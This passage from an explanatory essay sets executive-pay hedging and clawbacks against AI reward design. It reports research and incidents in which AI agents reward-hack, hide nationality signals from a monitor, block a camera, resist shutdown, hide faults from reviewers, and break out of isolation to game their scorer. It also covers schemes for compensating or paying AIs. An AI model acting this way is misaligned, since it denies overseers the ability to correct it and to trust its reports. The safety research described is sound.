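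Fabisik also tried to measure what US investors think of pledging. In October 2012 Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises shareholders on how to vote, proposed to treat any pledging as a failure of oversight. Shares in companies with pledging CEOs fell by 0.1% to 0.4% relative to others. She infers that investors would rather see a CEO borrow against shares than sell them. A month later ISS limited its objection to significant pledges, which it would judge case by case, and shares in companies whose CEOs had pledged more than 1% of all shares rose by 0.5% to 1%. Fabisik takes this as a sign that investors dislike heavy pledging. The rise could equally reflect relief, since the final policy was milder than the proposal even for heavy pledgers.

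The argument that pledging preserves a CEO's stake is sound if he would otherwise have sold shares. It is much weaker if he would have done without the money, or if he has pledged so much that an ordinary fall in the share price could force him to sell. So limiting the proportion of shares a CEO can pledge makes more sense than banning pledging completely.

### Rules and company bans

Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act addresses hedging by requiring disclosure. The Senate committee behind the provision worried that executives were using hedging contracts to escape requirements to hold stock for the long term. Under the rule that the SEC adopted in December 2018, when shareholders elect the board, a company must describe its policy on hedging by employees and directors. If it has no policy, it must disclose that or state that it generally permits hedging. The rule covers shares the company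 granted as pay and any others the person holds. The SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* (2019) stresses that no company has to restrict hedging or even have a policy.

Larger companies had to comply with the SEC's hedging disclosure rule for board elections in fiscal years starting in or after July 2019, and smaller ones a year later. According to the SEC's guide for small companies, foreign companies that file as "foreign private issuers" are exempt. Many companies already had hedging policies, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Dodd-Frank Act Hedging Disclosure Rule*. The rule may have pushed some of the others to adopt one, since few boards would want to tell shareholders that executives may bet against the company.

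The FSB's 2009 standards call on banks to make employees promise not to use personal hedging or insurance to undo the risk in their pay, and the EU and UK bonus rules require the same promise. The ban on insurance matters because a hedge such as a collar pays out when the share price falls, but not when a board cancels unvested shares through malus. A banker could cover that loss only by insuring against it separately. US clawback law is looser, since Rule 10D-1 stops a company from covering an executive's loss but lets him buy his own insurance.

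Pressure against pledging has come mainly from investors. In 2018, ISS opposed the election of 74 directors at large US companies over pledging, according to Fabisik. ISS-Corporate's *Share Pledges Lose Popularity as Companies Clamp Down* reports that many US companies now ban or restrict pledging. *Do Anti-Pledging Policies Have Unintended Consequences for Corporate Governance?* (2019) warns that bans had drawbacks for companies that adopted them to satisfy ISS, and casts doubt on whether one policy suits every company.

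These bans have not ended pledging. Shen and Zhang (2025), in *Share Pledging of Insiders and Corporate Debt Contracting*, describe it as widespread and lightly regulated. They argue that it can also raise the company's borrowing costs, so an executive's private loan may matter to the company's lenders as well as its shareholders.

### What outsiders can't see

US officers and directors must report a hedge within two business days, but investors may still miss it. Collars, forwards and swaps have typically appeared in a separate table for derivatives, with the details in footnotes. Jagolinzer and colleagues searched electronic filings by keyword and found 74 forwards from 1996 to 2002. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy used data collected by people who also read the paper filings, and found 444 over the same years. Even that count may be too low, because insiders were unsure for a long time what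 they had to report.

Electronic filing became compulsory in 2003, which makes searching easier, but the explanations are still not standardized. *Insider Trading by Other Means* (Verstein, 2025) discusses trades that insiders report under a catch-all code, where a reader can learn what took place only from a footnote.

Pledges are harder to track. US companies disclose the number of pledged shares only about once a year, without the size of the loan or the price that would trigger a margin call. An executive who repays the loan shortly before the reporting date and borrows again afterwards might never appear in the figures. Taiwan requires disclosure within five business days of each change, so researchers can date pledges there much more precisely.

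The US rule on hedging policies covers all employees, but only officers, directors and very large shareholders must report individual hedges, so a bank relying on a trader's promise not to hedge may have no public record to check it against. The large US samples are also old. The hedging data end in 2006, before the disclosure rule, and Fabisik's pledging data end in 2016. They can't show how many executives still hedge now that many companies forbid it, or whether those who still hedge have switched to contracts that are harder to find.

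## Training AI agents on delayed outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out some behaviour, a person or a program gives that behaviour a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An executive can hedge his shares because he owns them and wants the money, whereas an AI system does not own its reward and need not want it. Developers who want AI agents to pursue long-run results can still adapt deferral and malus, by waiting longer before they score an agent's work and by correcting scores that prove wrong. But agents learn slowly from late scores, and they can learn to manipulate the scoring.

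### Reward changes the system itself

A bonus influences a banker because he wants money and changes his behaviour to get it. Training changes an AI agent's behaviour directly, without relying on the agent to want the reward. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares it to an employer who connects a worker's brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make him a better engineer. He stresses that this leaves open what goals, if any, the system acquires. An agent rewarded for good reports might come to aim for good reports or for high scores, or it might just pick up habits that score well.

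In training an AI agent, deferral means scoring its behaviour by later results. Suppose a coding agent can repair a fault with a quick patch or a thorough fix. Every patch passes today's tests, but 40% break within a month. Thorough fixes pass 90% of the time, and those that pass never break. If the developer gives one point for passing today, the patch averages 1.0 and the fix 0.9, so training favours the patch. If the developer waits a month and gives the point only to repairs that passed and still work, the patch averages 0.6 and the fix 0.9, so training favours the fix.

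The equivalent of malus is rescoring the patch when it breaks and retraining the agent on the corrected score. If the developer has already trained on the first score, this is closer to clawback, except that nobody has to return anything. Retraining may not exactly undo the first adjustment, because later training has built on it. These parallels with executive pay are inferences; Carlsmith's own comparison is with employees who work to get good performance reviews.

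### How training sets a horizon

Two settings largely determine how far ahead training looks. One is the length of the episode, the stretch of behaviour over which the developer counts reward. The other is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At each step, training pushes the agent to maximize

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … up to the end of the episode,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1%. In a long episode the weights add up to about 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps. A factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000.

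Suppose a shortcut gains one point now and loses three points later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, training favours the shortcut if the loss comes more than 109 steps later. The executive who faced the same trade-off took the shortcut only if he was about to sell more than 75% of his shares. The end of an episode is like selling all of them, because losses after that point don't count.

A step does not take a fixed amount of time. One step might be a message to a user or a request to a website, so 100 steps could take a minute or several months.

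The developer can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which each day's agent either took one point for itself or gave ten points to the next day's agent. An agent trained only on one day's reward should learn to take the point. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore later days.

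Selection can also lengthen agents' horizons. If a developer trains 1,000 agents over 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, agents that sacrifice early games to win the last one are more likely to be kept.

### Why late results are hard to learn from

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, deferral is costly because impatient bankers want more money to wait. An AI system in training doesn't need to be paid to wait, but its developer still has to wait for the results. An agent that runs six-month projects one at a time produces two final scores a year. Running 1,000 copies produces more scores, but the first ones still take six months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

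It is also hard to tell which action caused the result. Suppose half of all projects succeed, and one decision among hundreds raises the chance of success by one percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 39,000 projects with that decision and 39,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. If a reviewer could score the decision immediately, and good decisions passed 20 percentage points more often than bad ones, about 100 of each would be enough. Training procedures have to learn from equally noisy data, although they do not run this kind of test.

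### How a late score invites manipulation

Delaying an AI agent's score helps only if the score is right, and an agent that acts for longer before anyone scores it has more chances to influence the evidence used to score it. At Wells Fargo, for example, Carrie Tolstedt withheld dismissal figures from the directors who were deciding her pay.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in AI training. Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the designer would not want. It can take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone to earn the high score. It is harder to catch because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

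Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and changing how they score the agent. That fails if they cannot spot it, and training against a weak monitor may teach an agent to evade the monitor. The researchers compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, trains each of an agent's steps only on that step's own score. The score includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's long-run prospects. The overseer can be a human or another model, but must not base the estimate on what happened afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a useless first step more likely because it makes a later reward easier to earn, whereas under MONA the step has to look worthwhile to the overseer.

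This is nearly the opposite of deferral in executive pay, though that comparison is also an inference. It resembles a board paying the CEO each year based on its own judgment of his strategy and giving him no shares. The board gives up the evidence it would get by waiting, but the CEO has less to gain from tampering with that evidence.

### Simple tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

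Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They gave both methods the same scores and changed only whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes with the same answer for every test. Its code passed these easily but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower scores in training but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

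In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

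A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary, but in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the nationality. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding, though it is still good evidence that training can produce hidden signals.

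The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in. To use invented step counts, an agent that delivers one box in 10 steps earns 0.90, while one that first blocks the camera with a box and then delivers both in a total of 30 steps earns 1.70. Agents with long training horizons learned to block the camera, but those trained with MONA did not.

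The researchers also tested horizons between these extremes. When the overseer's guidance was poor, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, and agents with very long ones cheated. Even with very noisy guidance, some intermediate horizon produced good work without cheating. The best horizon therefore depends on how good the early judgments are, much as a company's best choice between early and late pay depends on how informative its early reports are.

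In a further test directly relevant to deferral, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the lending decision in the loan environment and scored the summary by the result. The hidden signals came back because the summary's tone also swayed the frozen copy. So training each step on its own score did not prevent the hack once the score depended on results.

The researchers built these environments so that a hack was available, and the tests with language models had only two steps each. The results show that late rewards can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

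### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a brilliant plan if its overseer cannot recognize it as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. There is little reason to give up such moves in Go, where the rules determine exactly who won, but the sacrifice makes more sense where the score is unreliable.

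MONA also does not stop hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that looks up the expected answers. An agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

Better forecasters would not necessarily solve this. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well an application would score, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. Paying a CEO in shares has a similar weakness, because investors may bid up the price for reasons the board would not like.

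There is also a case for using more hindsight. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the simulated results of an AI system's answers, so that they reward useful advice over flattery. Farquhar and his co-authors cite this proposal but reply that using foresight and dealing with flattery in other ways will be safer for future superhuman systems. Hindsight seems better while the main problem is work that looks good and later fails, but foresight seems better once agents can tamper with the evidence. Farquhar and his co-authors advised against MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

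### Goals that outlast the episode

Training an agent over a short horizon does not guarantee that its goals will be short-term. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. A model with that goal and one whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time could earn the same reward, so training might produce either. He worries that the second model might behave well in training just so that it can gain power later, which he calls scheming.

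He describes two main ways such goals could arise. They may be the default, because goals do not naturally come with time limits. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still want somebody to solve it after the five minutes are up. Training might also lengthen a short-term goal. Suppose a model's curiosity sometimes distracts it from the work that earns reward. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over many years, it might decide to earn high scores now to protect that aim, and training would reinforce the change.

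There are good reasons to doubt both routes. Training does not directly favour concern for what happens after the episode, and it penalizes such concern when it lowers reward. The maths model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can also offer the coin-collecting model a few coins now or more coins later, and penalize it for choosing to wait. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because once it does, it could take the coins now to hide its goal.

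The second route also requires a series of tiny adjustments, each of which raises reward. Carlsmith doubts that a small change to a man's brain could turn his wish to spend time with his family into a devotion to the distant future. A goal with a slightly longer horizon might not raise reward. He does not rule the route out, because training sometimes follows paths that people would not expect.

The first route deserves more weight when developers want an agent to pursue long-run results. A developer might reward a model now for actions that seem likely to maximize the company's long-term profit. Carlsmith notes that the model could learn to pursue either the immediate reward or long-term profit itself. The developer wants the latter, which is a goal that extends beyond the episode. The coin test is less useful here because a good long-run agent should often choose to wait.

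MONA does not remove this possibility, because it limits what training rewards, not the goals the agent ends up with. Farquhar et al. accept that a model could still carry out multi-step hacks if it acquired a reason to do so from another source.

### Reward as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts. No employment contract covers every situation, because the parties cannot foresee everything and courts cannot verify everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, for similar reasons, developers cannot write a complete reward function and should plan for errors in it.

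They also point out that the comparison is imperfect, because an employee arrives with his own interests, while a designer chooses an AI system's goal. With an AI system, a conflict arises only if the designer specifies the goal wrongly, which they expect to happen routinely.

One standard remedy in economics is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of his decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, in which a social network could reward a photo-tagging system for advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity as well as for accurate tags. This is close to paying an executive in shares, though that comparison is an inference. It has the same drawback as giving shares to junior staff, since one photo tag has almost no visible effect on a large company's revenue.

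Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their other main lesson from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that strong rewards for measurable work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed if courtesy to other drivers is hard to score. The companies that cut research after adopting clawbacks fit the same pattern. An AI developer who rescores an agent's work only for provable faults could likewise push the agent towards harm that nobody can prove.

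*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework. Later work makes the theory more formal. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI, on the grounds that the performance measure in AI has an unusually transparent structure.

Other papers treat AI agents more like paid workers. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) has an example about paying an AI agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that agents maximize what the user pays them minus their costs, but notes that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. The assumption is much more plausible for the companies. A clawback clause could give a provider a reason to train its agent better, even if the agent has no interest in money.

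### Promising an agent a bonus

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) comes closest to deferred pay. It proposes a system for personal AI agents that work for the same user over many weeks. The system holds each bonus in escrow until someone has verified the result, and keeps a reserve that it releases only if the agent stays in service for a minimum number of reviews. The bonuses are credits for computing power, so they change what the agent can do next without retraining it.

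In Su's simulation, removing the rewards for long service changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%. Su attributes this to the other incentives already being strong enough. Su also programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, so the result does not show how a real agent would respond to deferral.

Su then gave real language models 60 tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting. Some prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The model solved 86.7% of the tasks with these prompts and 90% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a second, more expensive model with more time to think, and allowing one retry on any task, raised success to 100% at almost five times the cost. The experiment did not test a delayed bonus, but it gives little reason to expect that promising one would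 help.

The models also rarely claimed success when they had failed. At most 1.7% of claimed successes were false in any version of the experiment. This is compatible with the MONA results because Su's models only read about a bonus, while the Gemini models trained on a flawed score for many rounds. Su's tasks were also short and easy to check, and Su expects more false claims in longer work where the agent controls its own reporting.

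Su also cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one setting can spread to broader misbehaviour. This is a serious problem for malus in training. A bank can cancel a bonus two years late and still recover the right amount, but if a developer corrects a score that late, the agent may already have learned much more from it than the one behaviour it rewarded.

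## Whether an AI agent would accept losing its reward

An AI agent that valued a future payoff, such as the computing credits Su proposes to hold in escrow, could lose it if someone found a fault in its work. The agent would therefore have a reason to avoid faults, but also to stop anyone from finding them. If being corrected would end the payoff, the agent might also become more inclined to resist people who try to stop, retrain or overrule it. Not every agent would have these motives, because training adjusts an agent whether or not it wants reward.

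### Behaving well or hiding the fault

Suppose an agent loses a payoff R if a reviewer finds a fault, which happens with probability p. Its expected loss is p·R. It can lower p by working more carefully, and also by hiding faults or influencing the reviewer. If one of these methods costs the agent c and lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, it is worth using when

(p₀ − p₁)·R > c.

R multiplies the benefit of honest and dishonest methods alike, so a larger R strengthens both motives.

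In an invented example, careless work leads to forfeiture 40% of the time. Careful work costs the agent 10 credits of effort and lowers the risk to 5%. Some risk remains because the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. Hiding the faults costs 6 credits and leaves a 15% risk if the reviewer is hard to fool, or 2% if the reviewer is easy to fool. The table adds the cost of each method to the expected loss.

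| Payoff at stake | Careless | Careful | Hides, reviewer hard to fool | Hides, reviewer easy to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 |

With the reviewer who is hard to fool, the agent is careless when R is below 24, hides its faults when R is between 24 and 40, and works carefully when R is above 40. With the other reviewer, it never works carefully, however large R is. As R grows, the effort required matters less to the agent than the risk of forfeiture, so raising R produces careful work only if working carefully is less likely to end in forfeiture than hiding faults.

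Mistaken forfeitures can corrupt even a careful agent. If R is 1,000, an agent that has done nothing wrong still expects to lose 50 credits through the reviewer's errors, so it would pay up to 50 to influence the reviewer. It might also look for someone to cover the loss, as executives do when they hedge.

### Agents that worked on their own scoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other even though OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get it to pass them.

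This is good evidence that agents may act on the process that scores them, even when they recognise that doing so is outside their task. It does not show that they value deferred reward. They were trying to pass a test, nobody had promised them a later reward, and the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and found that those agents were often unreliable.

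Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way, so a larger reward would have strengthened only their motive to cheat. The laboratory participants who faced malus and a very high target were in a similar position. A developer could weaken an agent's motive to cheat by giving it credit for showing that its task is impossible.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and those that thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway had little left to lose. Malus cannot deter an agent that believes it has already forfeited everything, whereas partial forfeiture would leave it something to protect. Many of the agents tried to defeat a check that did not exist in OpenAI's set-up, so an agent's belief about p can matter more than p's true value.

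### An agent that wants what its overseer wants

An agent has no reason to resist a correction if it expects the correction to serve its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

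Suppose a robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot waits, a human who knows which case it is will switch it off only to prevent harm, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by letting a perfectly rational human decide, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either way.

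The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. In the example, the robot should wait only if the human errs less than a third of the time. If the robot were 98% sure the action was good, it would wait only for a human who erred less than about 4% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to defer. Deferring less is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that a self-driving car should not offer a toddler an off switch. But a confident robot will be hard to correct when it is wrong, and making it too unsure will leave it of little use.

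The original analysis models the robot's uncertainty as a normal distribution and human error with a simple formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Another weakness of the original analysis is that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with another source for the same information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

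The robot in this game has no private payoff at stake. Suppose it receives a payoff B for carrying out the action and nothing if the human switches it off. Acting at once is then worth 4 + B and waiting is worth 8 + 0.8·B, so the robot will disable the switch once B exceeds 20. If it receives B even when the human switches it off, waiting is better however large B is. Laux's model of dismissal works similarly, since a CEO who keeps his stock options when dismissed has less reason to look good early.

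A payoff that survives every shutdown would not deter faults. The developer could instead let the agent keep its payoff after a shutdown unless a reviewer finds a fault. This would remove much of the agent's reason to resist shutdown, but it would still have a motive to hide faults from the reviewer.

### Compensation for shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for correctable agents, and they required more of these agents than obeying an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

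One approach, utility indifference, changes the agent's goal so that shutdown is worth exactly as much to it as carrying on. If the agent expects 100 points from continuing and none after shutdown, the designer adds 100 points for shutdown. The agent then has no reason to put any effort into disabling its off switch. This resembles severance pay equal to everything an executive would have earned by staying.

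According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's team achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to protect or repair the switch, so it does not meet the third requirement. The compensation also has to match what the agent expects to earn. If the agent expects 120 points and the compensation stays at 100, it gains by preventing shutdown. If it expects only 80, it gains by provoking shutdown. A designer can write this adjustment into a mathematical goal, but a payment in credits fixed in advance would not adjust.

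### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and expects someone to switch it off after 50 more steps unless it disables the switch now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps it would gain by disabling the switch are worth about 0.05 points today. With 0.99 they are worth about 60 points, and with 0.999 about 950. The longer horizon that deferral is supposed to create therefore strengthens this agent's motive to resist shutdown.

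Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Suppose such an agent might run for one year or five. It prefers a five-year run that leaves a working product to one that leaves a broken product, but has no preference between any five-year run and any one-year run. It therefore has a reason to build something that will still work in year five, in case it runs that long, but plausibly has no reason to spend resources on preventing an earlier shutdown.

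Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train such agents with a reward function that gives less reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Thorstad describes later tests by Cullen and colleagues (2026), in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to postpone the end of the game. The trained agents chose the game's length almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

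The drawback is lost performance. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An ordinary agent would postpone the end and collect 100, but a neutral one would do so only half the time and average 50.5. It would still get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen's team compared each result only with the best possible result for that game length. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and notes that this one has no upper limit. The loss should be smaller where people, rather than the agent, decide how long the agent runs.

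POST also does not solve the problem of malus. A five-year run in which the agent loses its credits is as long as one in which it keeps them, so the agent may prefer to keep them and may hide a fault to do so.

### Whether agents would resist in the first place

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show much about the most dangerous cases. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing may cause a disaster, so an agent that cares even moderately about human wishes should prefer to stop. This is a fair objection to predictions of catastrophe, but it applies less to cancelled rewards, because a notice that the agent has lost its credits gives it no similar reason to welcome the loss.

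Experiments with existing models have had mixed results. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

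Those models may just have been trying to finish the task, and newer ones have replaced them. None had a payoff of its own to lose. According to *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, future agents could also resist shutdown by hiding their misalignment or manipulating their overseers, which a test with an announced shutdown would probably miss.

### Promising to pay an AI that owns up

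A developer could also pay an AI for revealing a problem instead of punishing it for having one. AIs seem to rarely disclose problems without such an offer. METR's search of about 1,300 records from the Hugging Face incident found at most six agents that considered reporting the misconduct, and none that tried to.

*Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny and two co-authors, proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. It defines early schemers as AIs that conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over the world. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal.

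A scheming AI with a 5% chance of achieving something it values at 1,000 should accept any offer worth more than 50 to it. A promise of 63 is enough if it thinks the developer is 80% likely to pay, but the promise has to exceed 500 if it thinks payment is only 10% likely. An AI with a 60% chance of success would want more than 600 even if it trusted the developer completely. Stastny and colleagues accept that doubt forces developers to offer more, and they treat credible commitment as a fundamental challenge.

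It is also unclear what to offer an AI. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that an AI might want to take actions that humans reward highly, or might want help with harmless long-term aims. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that AIs that value each additional resource less than the last would need very few resources to be satisfied. But if an AI cares only about its score in the current episode, a payment next year is worth nothing to it. The developer may also have replaced the model by then, and the old model might not count a payment to its successor as its own.

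Even an AI that wanted the payment might not believe the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. Developers already put models into invented situations, such as a test Thorstad describes in which Claude 4 read fictional e-mails about a plan to shut it down. A model that knows about such tests has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another one.

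*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verify and complete soon. These deals require less trust but give up the main advantage of deferral. A developer that pays at once may be paying for a false or incomplete confession, but if it waits until it can check the confession, the AI has to trust it for longer.

### What an agent could do to collect early

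An agent with credits in escrow could try to get them before the review ends. It might persuade the reviewer to finish early, or break into the system that holds the credits. The agents in the July incident reached systems that OpenAI had meant to keep closed to them, so a developer can't assume an escrow account is safe just because the agent lacks permission to use it.

If an agent valued credits, the long-service reserve in Su's proposal would give it a reason to do well in each review, but also a reason to stop its owner from replacing it before the last review. Releasing part of the reserve on early replacement would weaken the agent's motive to prevent replacement, but would also leave it with less to lose from poor work.

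The company that supplies the agent could instead put up a deposit, which it would lose if the agent's work failed. The agent would need no payoff of its own, so it would gain no new reason to resist correction. The company might hide faults, as executives do, but auditors and courts have more experience with companies than with software.

### Conditions for a correctable agent

| Condition | Support |
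|---|---|
| The agent wants what its overseer wants, is unsure what that is, and trusts the overseer's judgement | Proved by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for a simple model; no one knows how to guarantee it in a trained agent |
| The agent has no preference about when shutdown comes | Cullen and colleagues' results on small grids, as Thorstad reports them |
| The agent cannot influence the reviewer or reach the escrow | METR's findings show why this matters, but not how to achieve it |
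| Shutdown alone does not cost the agent its payoff | An inference from the off-switch game and Laux's model; untested |
| The agent values a later payment and believes the promise | Conjecture |

The last condition matters most for deferred pay, because malus cannot influence an agent that does not care about the payment or expects never to receive it. The other conditions matter more once this one holds, because an agent that values the payment has a reason to resist losing it. Researchers could test this directly by offering agents a payment they have already shown they will work for, varying whether a shutdown cancels it, and measuring how often the agents tamper with the review or the shutdown switch.
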